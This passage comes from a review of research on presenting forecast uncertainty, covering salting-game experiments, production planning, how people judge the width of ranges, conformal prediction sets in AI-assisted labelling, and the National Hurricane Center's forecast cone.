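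Every player saw the same point forecasts. Group A also knew that the errors varied from day to day, that they averaged about 2°F, and that the temperature would fall within that distance of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. Group B saw the standard deviation of each night's error. Group C saw the standard deviation and the chance of frost. The researchers drew the temperatures from the distributions given by the forecasts and standard deviations, so the stated widths were right.

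| Group | Players | Expected profit per month | Variance of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: point forecast and average error | 17 | 14,180 tokens | 46.4 million |
| B: each night's standard deviation | 19 | 15,590 tokens | 32.0 million |
| C: standard deviation and chance of frost | 15 | 15,840 tokens | 33.8 million |

Expected profit is what a player's choices would earn on average if the same nights were repeated many times. Groups B and C had expected profits 10% to 12% higher than group A's, and took less risk. The three groups' actual profits were almost identical, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. Everyone faced the same 90 temperatures, so adding players would not have averaged out the luck.

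The better-informed players had a large advantage in the first month but only a weakly significant one in the third. Roulston and colleagues compared a player who follows the best rule with one who salts whenever the forecast is within 2°F of freezing. These players would act differently on six nights in the first month, two in the second and three in the third, so the better-informed players had fewer chances to profit in the later months. Group A may also have learned from experience. The researchers didn't vary the order of the months, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

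Psychologists at the University of Washington adapted the game to test what happens when forecasts get worse. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) reported that players with uncertainty information made better decisions, and that their advantage grew with the size of the errors. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes an experiment of this kind in detail.

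LeClerc recruited 304 students and analyzed data from 284 of them. Each played 120 nights with the same costs as the road manager in the decision theory section ($1,000 for salt, $6,000 for an unsalted freeze), so the threshold for salting was again a 17% chance of frost. Players received one real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000. The forecast lows were all between 32°F and 37°F. On half the nights, the forecasts missed by 3.3°F on average. For the other half, LeClerc reused the same point forecasts but doubled the standard deviation of the errors, which raised the average miss to 6.5°F.

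The table gives the extra cost of each group's choices per night, compared with the best policy.

| What players saw | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast low only | $140 | $521 |
| Forecast low and advice on whether to salt | $127 | $459 |
| Forecast low and percentage chance of frost | $91 | $355 |
| Forecast low and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $89 | $320 |

The best policy cost $924 a night with small errors and $1,000 with large ones. Knowing the chance of frost therefore cut the total cost by about 5% with small errors and by 11% to 13% with large ones.

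When forecast errors were large, the chance of frost was never below 26%, so the right policy was to salt every night. LeClerc compared 22 nights on which salting was right whether errors were large or small. Players who saw the chance of frost salted more often when errors were large (72% of the time, against 64% when errors were small). The other players, who had only a run of badly wrong forecasts to judge by, salted less often when errors were large (58% against 63%).

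These results come from the 150 players who started with small forecast errors. Among the 134 who started with large errors, the type of forecast made no significant difference, even after the errors shrank. A few weeks of bad forecasts seem to have discouraged those players from using the information at all.

Stating the chance of frost made players' decisions less sensitive to forecast errors, but there is no clear sign that it did the same for their trust. Players who saw the chance of frost rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.6 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, against 2.1 for those who saw only a temperature. But trust fell in every group when the errors grew, and LeClerc found no significant difference in how far it fell.

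The advice group did no better than the players who saw only a temperature, though it should have done best. A simulated decision aid told the group to salt whenever the chance of frost was 17% or more, and a player who always followed it would have had no extra cost. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, reports that advice did help in this line of research when experimenters gave it together with the probability. People may want to see the reason for a recommendation before they follow it.

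Even the players who saw the chance of frost fell far short of what decision theory recommends. Only 2 of these 155 players described weighing the chance against the ratio of the two costs. The few who reported a cutoff put it at about 31% when they gave a percentage and 27 days in 100 when they gave a frequency, both well above the optimal 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, players who saw it salted less often than players who didn't, perhaps because 20% sounds small.

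### Temperature ranges

LeClerc's players saw a probability of frost but no interval. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided on precautions. People given intervals with a stated probability were better at identifying unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower range of outcomes and were more decisive than people given only a point forecast.

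People who see only a single number imagine a range around it, and that range can be wider than the right one. This would explain why people expect a narrower range after seeing an interval. Similarly, LeClerc's players who saw only a temperature and reported a cutoff put it at 34°F on average, two degrees above freezing, so they were allowing for errors that nobody had described to them.

In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) found in two experiments that the advantage of intervals over point forecasts didn't depend on education and extended well beyond students, who might find intervals easier to use because they are used to numbers. In Grounds's dissertation, which covers three salting studies, people who were better with numbers made better decisions, but giving people numerical uncertainty did not substantially harm any group.

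In *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts*, undergraduates used a temperature forecast to choose the most probable of several outcomes. On average, they were more likely to choose correctly when they also saw a table or bar graph of the uncertainty, but in some cases this information misled them.

### Deciding how much to produce

Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, found that intervals didn't improve decisions about how much of each of several products to make for the following week. Each participant saw a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. Being a unit short cost either twice or half as much as having one left over. People given intervals were also less inclined than those given point forecasts to produce extra when shortages cost more, or to cut production when leftovers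 did.

This is the newsvendor problem from the decision theory section. If a missing unit costs 2 and a spare one costs 1, the planner should produce the 67th percentile of demand. If demand is normally distributed, that is 0.43 standard deviations above the point forecast. Here are the costs of some alternatives when the standard deviation is one unit.

| Amount produced | Distance above the forecast | Expected cost |
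|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 0 | 1.20 |
| Best amount | 0.43 | 1.09 |
| Top of the 50% interval | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Top of the 95% interval | 1.96 | 1.99 |

A planner who ignores the uncertainty and produces the forecast amount pays only 10% more than the best possible. One who produces the top of the 95% interval to be safe pays 82% more. A planner therefore has much more to lose by misusing an interval than to gain by using it well.

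Goodwin and colleagues propose a rule of thumb and find that people who applied it to 85% intervals would make nearly optimal decisions. If demand is normally distributed, the best amount lies about 30% of the way from the centre of such an interval to its end, which few people would guess without help.

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal compared people who saw only a product's past demand with people who also read scenarios of its prospects. Those who read the scenarios made production decisions further from the best ones.

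### Why intervals helped in one task and not the other

The salting player only decides whether to salt, and a range clearly helps, because if all of it is well above freezing, salting is probably unnecessary. The production planner has to turn the range into a single amount, and the forecast doesn't give the right one. The planner can also make larger mistakes, since the amount can be too high by any margin, while the salting player can only choose wrongly between two options.

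The difference might also arise because LeClerc's players saw the chance of frost, exactly the number they needed for their decision, while Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson's participants had no equivalent. But group B in the earlier salting game saw only a standard deviation and did nearly as well as group C, which also saw the chance of frost. The gap of 250 tokens wasn't significant, although groups of 15 and 19 are too small to reveal a modest benefit. So people may not need the probability to make a yes-or-no decision. For a planner, the equivalent of the chance of frost would be the 67th percentile, which a forecaster can publish only after learning the planner's costs.

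Stating the probability didn't help in *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) either. In the study, 138 people chose a ship for a voyage across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000, plus £8,000 if the ice was more than a metre thick, and a large ship cost £5,000. People chose no better when they read the chance of thick ice in words than when they saw one of three kinds of graph. Out of three decisions for each type of forecast, experts got 1.81 right on average and non-experts 1.67, compared with 1.5 expected from coin tosses. Part of the problem is the scoring, because the researchers put the break-even chance of thick ice at 56%, but with these costs the two ships cost the same on average at 50%, which was the chance in one of the three decisions.

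Players in both salting games were paid and received feedback, but Mulder and colleagues gave their participants neither. Feedback may help people use uncertainty information, but it can also mislead them. LeClerc's players should have salted the road when the chance of frost was 20%, yet a player who didn't would see no frost four times out of five. LeClerc suggests that players underestimated the chance of frost because it was rare, which would explain why most of their mistakes were failures to salt.

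None of these experiments varied the type of decision, the feedback and the stated probability separately, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain. The possible gains were also modest in both tasks. If demand is normally distributed, the planner in Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson's task would save at most 9% by using an interval perfectly instead of producing the amount given by the point forecast, and a study could easily miss part of a gain that small.

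### What a wide range suggests to readers

People also draw conclusions about the forecaster from the width of a range. A wide range is more likely to contain the outcome, but it also suggests that the forecaster doesn't know much. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, tested which impression is stronger. In five experiments, 923 people in Britain, Norway and the United States compared forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C.

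Across the experiments that offered three possible answers, 45% of people treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide range. The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked which forecast "conveys" more certainty or uncertainty, most people associated the wide range with uncertainty. When they asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, about 40% chose the wide range. That is still low, because the wide range contains every value in the narrow one and so can't be less likely to be right.

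Løhre and colleagues explained that the ranges covered different countries or different parts of the world, but this didn't change people's answers. In one experiment, participants also rated the team with the narrow range as slightly more expert, at 3.3 to 3.5 on a scale where 3 was neutral. In a sixth experiment, 105 students in Oslo read both ways of thinking about width. They found it more intuitive that wide ranges mean uncertainty, but only by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, so many people can see both sides.

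Stating probabilities alongside ranges can reverse which forecaster people think is more certain. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, described two geologists who predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. One gave a range of 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km, and 88% of readers thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. In a second experiment, the geologists predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave 4 to 7 km "with 50% probability" and the other 2 to 9 km "with 90% probability". This time, 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain.

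Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, discuss evidence that people sometimes don't realise a graphic shows uncertainty. For example, they could take a bar from 16 to 24 degrees to show the day's low and high.

### Right inside the range, wrong outside it

Readers' judgements change again once they know what happened. In the lava experiment, the flow reached 45, 55 or 65 km, always beyond the narrow range. Readers then rated the geologist who gave the wide range as quite correct when the flow reached 45 km, and no less correct when it reached 55 km, the edge of that range.

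The flood experiment makes the problem clearer because the two geologists' forecasts were consistent with each other. Both fit a normal distribution with a mean of 5.5 km and a standard deviation of 2.2 km, in which the middle 50% runs from 4 to 7 km and the middle 90% from about 2 to 9 km. Participants then read that the water had spread 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the version. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they rated the wide forecast 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2. They marked the narrow forecast down for missing the outcome, although a 50% interval should miss half the time.

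Wording can make people treat the end of a range as a less strict limit. When the researchers described the top of a range as a value that "can" occur, participants also regarded higher outcomes as consistent with the forecast.

Løhre and colleagues report that Yaniv and Foster found in 1995 that people sometimes prefer a narrow range that misses the correct answer to a wide one that includes it. Yaniv and Foster describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Preferring the narrow range is often reasonable. Løhre and colleagues give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C, which is almost certainly right but useless to a visitor. A forecast of 15 to 18°C is more helpful, even if the temperature turns out to be 19°C.

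### The temptation to narrow a range

These reactions can give forecasters a reason to narrow their ranges on exactly the days that call for wide ones. Suppose a forecaster loses a little standing, $c$, for each degree of width, and a fixed amount, $k$, for each miss, however large. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, an interval of half-width $x$ costs the forecaster on average

$$2cx + 2k\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{x}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

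With $\Phi$ and $\phi$ as in the stock-ordering formula, the best half-width satisfies

$$\phi\!\left(\tfrac{x}{\sigma}\right)=\frac{c\,\sigma}{k}$$

The right-hand side grows with $\sigma$. The normal density $\phi$ is highest at zero, so $x/\sigma$ must shrink, and coverage therefore falls as forecasting gets harder.

The forecaster in the first section has a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on difficult ones. If $c$ and $k$ make a true 90% interval of ±1.64 the forecaster's best choice on calm days, the forecaster does best on difficult days with ±2.14, which covers 52% of outcomes. A true 90% interval on those days would be ±4.93. If the standard deviation rises above about 3.9, the best interval has zero width, and the forecaster publishes a point forecast.

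The interval score avoids this problem because its penalty for a miss grows with the distance between the interval and the outcome. Readers' judgments of misses fall somewhere between the two, since Teigen and colleagues' participants judged narrow misses less harshly than wide ones.

The pressure to give narrow ranges also depends on how soon the outcome arrives. A weather forecaster whose ranges are too narrow will visibly miss many outcomes within weeks. Nobody will know before 2100 whether a range for the end of the century was too narrow, and until then the forecaster gets credit for seeming certain. Quick outcomes can also encourage ranges that are too wide. If readers remember only whether the outcome fell inside the range, a forecaster gains by widening it every day, even on calm days. Either pressure weakens the link between the width of the range and the expected error.

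It is less clear how far real forecasters give in to this pressure. Løhre and colleagues point out that people consistently give ranges that are too narrow for the confidence they state, and suggest that the preference for informative ranges helps explain why. That is consistent with the pressure, but it doesn't show that forecasters narrow their ranges most on difficult days.

The penalty for publishing a range may also be smaller than forecasters fear. Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured how people use advice when money depends on it. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people first predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences, then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a confidence interval. For example, an adviser might predict that two American football teams would score 45 points in total, with a 75%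 chance of between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's.

In 11 of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies, people were more likely to follow advice when it came with an interval, although the difference wasn't always significant. The result didn't depend on the quality of the advice, whether people knew the adviser's record, or whether the interval was 75% or 95%. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people whose own guess falls outside the interval may take this as a sign that their guess is unreasonable.

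Løhre and colleagues asked for impressions of two forecasters side by side, whereas Gaertig and Simmons showed people one adviser and measured their choices, so both results could be true. A forecaster with no competitors risks little by publishing an honest range, but one whose competitors publish narrower ranges may look worse. Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisers, at least when they couldn't easily check the advisers' accuracy.

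### What a point-forecast group can't show

Almost all of these experiments lack a group given fixed-width intervals, which is needed to test whether changing the width helps. Gaertig and Simmons's intervals made advice more persuasive even though the width was the same for every game within a sports study, such as 15 points either side for every football game.

The same doubt applies to the salting experiments. Within each half of LeClerc's game, the forecast low had a correlation of about −0.91 with the chance of frost, so it accounted for about 83% of the variation in that chance. A player who knew the typical size of the errors could have worked out most of the probabilities from the point forecast. Players who were given the probabilities probably made better decisions mainly because they did not have to do that conversion themselves. The errors doubled between the two halves, so comparing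 the halves comes closer to a test of changing width, but the control group was given no error figure.

Savelli and Joslyn found that people given intervals were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, which suggests that they notice the width. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, likewise found that people made more cautious choices when the distribution they saw was wider. Neither result shows how much better people decide when the width changes than when it stays constant.

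Roulston and colleagues' game is a partial exception, because group A was told the average error, 2°F, while group B saw a new error figure beside each night's forecast. An ideal player in group A could have used 2°F as a constant width, so B's advantage might come from the changes in width. But some of A's players may have ignored the average, since they were given it only as a general statement. The experiment would need another group that saw "±2°F" beside every forecast to separate the effect of a changing width from the effect of having an error figure in view.

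## Experiments that compare varying width with fixed width

To test a varying width directly, researchers can show one group a range of the same width beside every forecast and another group a range that widens when the forecast is likely to be wrong. Both groups then know that the forecasts are uncertain, but only the second can tell hard cases from easy ones.

Few researchers have tested varying width against fixed width. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on people who decide with help from AI, found little work on the uncertainty of numerical predictions. The best test so far uses lists of possible answers, which get longer when a model is less sure.

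### Lists of fixed and varying length

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, report a preregistered randomised trial with three tasks. People named everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in Reddit comments, or sorted names in Wikipedia sentences into types such as "athlete" or "political party". The photograph and name tasks each had 20 possible answers, and the emotion task had 10.

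The experiment split 450 people evenly among three tasks. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 always saw three suggestions from an AI model, and 50 saw a conformal set, a list whose length depends on the model's confidence. Each person labelled 100 photographs or 50 texts, could choose an answer that wasn't on the list, and saw the right answer after each choice.

To match the coverage of the two kinds of list, the researchers used a separate set of examples to measure how often a fixed list of three suggestions included the right answer, then set the conformal method to the same rate. They told people this rate in a message such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the suggestions. On the examples people saw, the fixed lists had slightly higher coverage, which if anything favoured them.

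| Task | Coverage, always three | Coverage, varying | Average length, varying | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.0008 | 0.7 |

People given lists of varying length were more accurate in all three tasks than people given lists of fixed length. In the emotion task, they chose correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% with fixed-length lists.

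The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage of the varying lists. Two-sided tests would double them, but all three would stay below 0.05. The researchers departed from their registered plan by using a simpler statistical test and by replacing a collection of tweets that turned out to contain many in other languages. Neither change seems likely to have produced the result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because three separate sets of people all did better with varying lists. The varying lists did not reliably save time, since people were significantly faster with them only on the names.

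### Shorter lists or better warnings

The varying lists were more informative about difficulty than the fixed ones, but they were also shorter. Cresswell and colleagues credit both properties, and their main experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Much of the benefit seems to come from short lists on easy cases. People with varying lists had their largest advantage on photographs where the varying list held one answer. Such photographs were common, since an average length of 1.68 means that at least 32% of the photographs came with no more than one suggestion.

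A list with one answer shows people the model's top choice, which was often better than their own. The model's top choice was right for 67.2% of the emotions, compared with 59.1% for people using varying lists, and it was also more accurate than they were on the names. People who saw three suggestions couldn't tell which one the model ranked first, because the researchers showed neither scores nor rankings. So the comparison partly tests whether it helps to reveal the model's top choice. A fixed list with that choice marked would have been harder to beat.

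In a follow-up on the emotions task, the researchers made the varying lists longer without changing the target coverage. Another 50 people saw these.

| Lists | Average length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Varying, original | 2.49 | 59.1% |
| Varying, longer | 2.77 | 56.9% |
| Always three | 3 | 55.4% |

The advantage over fixed lists fell from 3.7 percentage points to 1.5 as the difference in length fell from 0.51 answers to 0.23. Both are about 7 points per answer removed, as expected if the whole benefit came from shorter lists. But each advantage has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the data also fit a sizeable benefit from the warning. The longer lists may also have followed difficulty less closely, since the researchers made them with a less well-tuned version of the conformal method.

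A second follow-up replaced the model for the photographs with a weaker one, whose first choice was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Compared with the weaker model, the better one helped people with varying lists a great deal and people with fixed lists much less, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both kinds of list. With the better model, more of the varying lists shrank to one answer, while the fixed lists still had three.

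The long lists did identify hard cases. People who worked alone also made more mistakes and took longer on those examples. But a warning was of little use in these tasks, because everyone had to choose one answer and could not decline, hedge or get a second opinion. In theory, a changing width is most valuable when people have those options.

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying lists also tell people better when to trust the model, but the evidence is weak. People chose an answer from the varying lists 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With fixed lists they did so 97%, 94% and 99% of the time, which is above the stated coverage but close to the lists' actual coverage of 95%, 94% and 98%. That leaves a two-point gap for the photographs as the main sign of too much trust.

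### Other trials with lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, showed people the same image with lists of candidate categories of different lengths. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 blurred images into 16 categories, with 16 lists per image. People were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy images, which almost everyone got right anyway. This comparison counts only lists that included the right answer, so it leaves out the main drawback of short lists, which is that they miss the right answer more often.

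The result supports the idea that shorter lists help by leaving fewer wrong answers to choose from. The same image appeared with lists of many lengths, so people can't have learned much about an image's difficulty from the length of its list. The researchers published their data, so someone could compare fixed, varying and shuffled lengths without recruiting new participants. That comparison would measure the benefit of removing wrong answers, but it couldn't show whether people learn to treat a long list as a warning.

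Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested a rule that people must answer from the list. Accuracy was higher under the rule than when people could choose something else, across all the coverage levels that worked well. People who were free to leave the list sometimes found the right answer when the list omitted it, but more often they answered wrongly when the list contained it. The rule can still do harm in individual cases, because someone who would have been right alone must be wrong if the list omits the answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) is about limiting this harm.

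*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. The study assigned 600 people to one of four displays: no help, the model's first choice, its top ten choices, or a conformal set, which is a list of varying length. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets.

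The lists of varying length did best on images that the researchers had corrupted, for example with blur or snow, and that were hard for the model. On the half of these images where the lists were shorter, averaging 30 suggestions, people were right 45% of the time, compared with 36% with ten suggestions and 24% without help. On the other half, where the lists averaged 91 suggestions, people were right 51% of the time, about the same as without help (52%) but more often than with ten suggestions (30%).

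The long lists may have kept people from trusting the model on images it was likely to get wrong. But the varying lists contained the right answer for 90% of these hard images, while the ten suggestions contained it for only 60% of those in the first half and 20% of those in the second. People may have done worse with ten suggestions just because the right answer was usually missing.

On easy corrupted images, both displays always included the right answer, but people were less accurate with lists of varying length (80%) than with ten suggestions (86%). Each of the ten suggestions came with a score, so this display also showed how confident the model was in each case, similar to the Denver forecasters' ranges of constant width with changing probabilities. The study therefore compares two ways of showing uncertainty that changes from case to case.

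Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran further registered trials to see who benefits from varying lists. They compared three ways of setting list length, which aimed for the right coverage on average, the right coverage within each group of cases, or a chosen average length. List length varied from case to case under all three, so the trials don't show whether varying lists beat fixed ones. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the largest and smallest gains in accuracy that groups made over people without help.

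Giving every group equal coverage, the usual standard for good intervals, made the gains more unequal here. It meant longer lists for groups that were hard for the model and shorter lists for groups that were easy, and people gained more from the shorter lists. The researchers recommend similar list lengths across groups instead. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that long lists help mainly by warning people, since the hard groups got longer lists and their gain shrank relative to that of the other groups.

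A tool can also warn users by giving no answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians who were diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure. Withholding some of the model's predictions reduced the harm from relying on them too much, but also led clinicians to miss more diagnoses. People may take a missing prediction to mean that the model found nothing, rather than that it was unsure.

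### How far lists can stand in for numerical ranges

Lists and numerical ranges have the same definition of coverage, and both can grow when a case is difficult. The trials with lists show that, after a short introduction, members of the public can use a display whose size changes. The rest of the result is harder to apply to numerical ranges.

People who label a photograph can see it for themselves, so they can combine their own judgement with a short list of possible labels from the model. A road manager usually has no separate view of tomorrow's temperature. A narrow range changes the manager's estimate of the chance of frost, rather than removing tempting wrong answers as a short list does.

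A numerical range also normally comes with a point forecast, so it shows the model's best guess whatever its width. The fixed lists of three did not identify that guess. If much of the benefit of varying the lists came from revealing it on easy cases, varying the width of a numerical range would help less than varying the lists did.

The list of answers that helps a person most can leave out the most likely answer. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give an example with three answers whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The person often confuses the most likely answer with the other two but never confuses those two with each other. With a list of just the two less likely answers, the person is right 60% of the time. A conformal set adds answers in order of probability, so it always includes the most likely one. The best conformal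 set in this example lists all three answers, and with it the person is right 49% of the time.

De Toni and colleagues then built lists of answers that avoid common confusions and tested them on simulated people, whose mistakes were modelled on real people's. On the noisiest images, accuracy was 87.4% with these lists, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 60.3% without help. In their tests on artificial data, the better lists were longer on average, so a shorter list isn't always better. The same method can't be applied to a temperature range, which can't leave out the values in its middle.

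The trials also score people by how often they are right. Hullman and colleagues object that accuracy does not reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others. The width is useful to the road manager and the shop because of those differences.

Experiments with numerical ranges have tested how showing a model's uncertainty affects people's use of its forecasts, rather than comparing varying width with fixed width. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), 95 people estimated apartment rents and then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Those who saw the prediction's whole distribution moved closer to the model. In *Should I Follow this Model?*, Leffrang and Müller had 79 students forecast the number of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients and revise their answers after seeing a model's forecast. A 95% band around the forecast did not significantly change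 how closely they followed it. When the display showed 20 possible paths instead, their final answers were about 45% further from the model's than with a point forecast, although the model's median error was 10.9 beds and theirs was 17.7.

No one in either study saw ranges of constant width. No published trial appears to have compared numerical intervals of varying width with fixed-width intervals of the same coverage.

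### The missing trial

A good trial would give every group the same point forecasts and change only the intervals. The varying and fixed intervals should have the same coverage and the same average width. This isn't possible if the varying intervals are correct, because they are then narrower on average than fixed ones with the same coverage.

Exaggerating the variation solves this. In the weather example, intervals of ±1.39 on calm days and ±6.30 on difficult ones cover 90% of all days and average ±3.85, just like the fixed intervals. They cover 84% of calm days and 96% of difficult ones, so they aren't ideal, but any advantage they have must come from the link between width and difficulty. The trial could use four groups:

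| Intervals | Calm days | Difficult days | Overall coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | ±3.29 |
| Exaggerated | ±1.39 | ±6.30 | 90% | ±3.85 |
| Fixed | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 90% | ±3.85 |
| Shuffled | ±1.39 or ±6.30 at random | ±1.39 or ±6.30 at random | 79% | ±3.85 |

Comparing exaggerated intervals with fixed ones tests the value of varying the width with the likely size of the error. Comparing correct intervals with exaggerated ones shows how much people gain when the widths are accurate. Shuffled intervals, which are also used as a statistical check on forecasts, would show whether people react to changes in width that are unrelated to the likely error. The researchers would have to tell the group shown shuffled intervals that the coverage is 79%, because those intervals would have to be wider on average to reach 90%.

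The decisions should include some where the width matters, such as whether to salt when the forecast is 2 degrees above freezing, and some where it doesn't. Players could also order stock, once with unequal costs for ordering too much and too little, and once with equal costs. With equal costs they should ignore the width, so a player who orders more on wide days is reacting to the width without using it well. Some rounds should let players pay to wait or to pass the decision on, which the trials with lists did not allow.

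Interval width and point forecast should vary independently, because otherwise players could tell from the point forecast alone how hard the outcome is to predict. Researchers should score choices by their expected cost, as in the salting game, so that luck on a few nights doesn't decide the result. Players also need enough rounds with feedback to learn that wider intervals go with larger errors.

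The trial would have to be much larger than the one with lists, whose effect sizes of 0.4 to 0.7 included the benefit of shorter lists. Matched intervals remove that benefit. If the remaining effect is 0.25, the trial needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 in each group, the chance would be only about 25%.

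## Institutions that publish or act on forecast ranges

Several large institutions have had to decide without trial evidence whether to vary the width of their forecast ranges. Few have measured how the choice affected anyone's decisions.

| Institution | What the range is for | What sets the width | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Hurricane Center | The path of a storm | Five years of past errors, the same for every storm | The public, broadcasters, emergency managers |
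| Bank of England (fan charts) | Inflation, growth, unemployment | Past errors since 2004, sometimes adjusted by judgement | Financial markets, the media, the Bank's own committee |
| US Federal Reserve | Growth, unemployment, inflation, interest rates | Twenty years of past errors, with a separate verbal assessment | Financial markets, the media |
| Grid operators in Belgium and California | Spare electricity capacity | Each day's forecast conditions | Software that works out how much to buy |

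### One cone for every hurricane

When a tropical storm forms, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map of the storm's forecast path with a cone around it. The cone encloses circles drawn around the forecast positions at several times up to five days ahead. According to the Center's update for the 2026 season, each circle is large enough to hold two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors from 2021 to 2025. In the Atlantic, the radius is 95 nautical miles (176 km) three days ahead and 200 (370 km) five days ahead.

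Every storm gets the same circles all season. Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast*, drawing on the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, explains that the cone's shape still varies because a fast storm spreads the circles out and a slow one bunches them together. A longer or more squat cone therefore reflects the storm's speed, not the forecasters' confidence.

Suppose that half of all storms are easy to forecast and half are hard. Three days ahead, the error in each direction has a standard deviation of 45 nautical miles for easy storms and 90 for hard ones. A circle with a radius of 95 nautical miles then holds the storm's centre 66% of the time overall, but 89% of the time for easy storms and 43% for hard ones. To hold the centre about two-thirds of the time in both cases, the circles would need radii of 67 and 133 nautical miles. A town 100 nautical miles to one side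 of the forecast path is just outside the published cone for both kinds of storm, but the chance that the centre passes at least that far to the town's side is 1.3% for an easy storm and 13% for a hard one.

In 2026 the Center also began testing a cone with 90% coverage instead of two-thirds. It uses ellipses instead of circles because storms can be off course by a different amount than they are early or late. The cone's size is still based on errors from all storms of the past five years. In the example, a 90% circle based on pooled errors has a radius of 162 nautical miles and holds nearly 100% of easy storms but only 80% of hard ones. The new cone will therefore miss less often, but it will still be the same size for easy and hard storms.

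The Center bases the axes of its ellipses on the 90th percentiles of the errors along and across the storm's path. If the two percentiles are calculated separately and the errors are normal and independent, the ellipse would hold the storm's centre only 74% of the time, because the storm can miss in either direction, along the path or across it. For 90% coverage, the axes would have to be about 30% longer.

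### Storm-by-storm estimates

The size of a storm's track error is partly predictable. In *Prediction of Consensus Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Error*, James Goerss of the US Naval Research Laboratory tested this on the Atlantic hurricane seasons of 2001 to 2003. The forecast was a "consensus", the average of up to five weather models, and its spread was the models' average distance from it. The correlation between spread and error was 0.28 two days ahead and 0.63 four days ahead. The limit for a perfect forecaster is about 0.89 here. This is higher than the 0.80 given earlier because an error that combines two directions depends less on luck. Weak storms also had larger errors than strong ones.

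Goerss's regression on spread, storm strength and other predictors explained 15% to 20% of the variance in the error up to three days ahead, and 45% to 50% at four and five days. Adding a constant to each predicted error gave the radius of a circle that held the storm's centre 72% to 74% of the time. The table compares these radii, in nautical miles, with the fixed radii that the Center used then and uses now.

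| Hours ahead | Fixed, 2001–03 | Storm by storm, 2001–03 | Fixed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 81 | 30 to 140 | 39 |
| 48 | 150 | 55 to 260 | 62 |
| 72 | 225 | 65 to 550 | 95 |
| 96 | 282 | 90 to 1,000 | 134 |
| 120 | 374 | 125 to 1,175 | 200 |

Two storms from September 2003 show the difference. Five days ahead, the models agreed about Hurricane Isabel, and the regression gave a radius of about 150 nautical miles. Isabel ended up just inside it. For Hurricane Kate, one model was more than 1,000 nautical miles from the consensus, and the radius was about 800. Kate ended up about 600 nautical miles from the forecast position, inside that radius but far outside the standard radius of 374.

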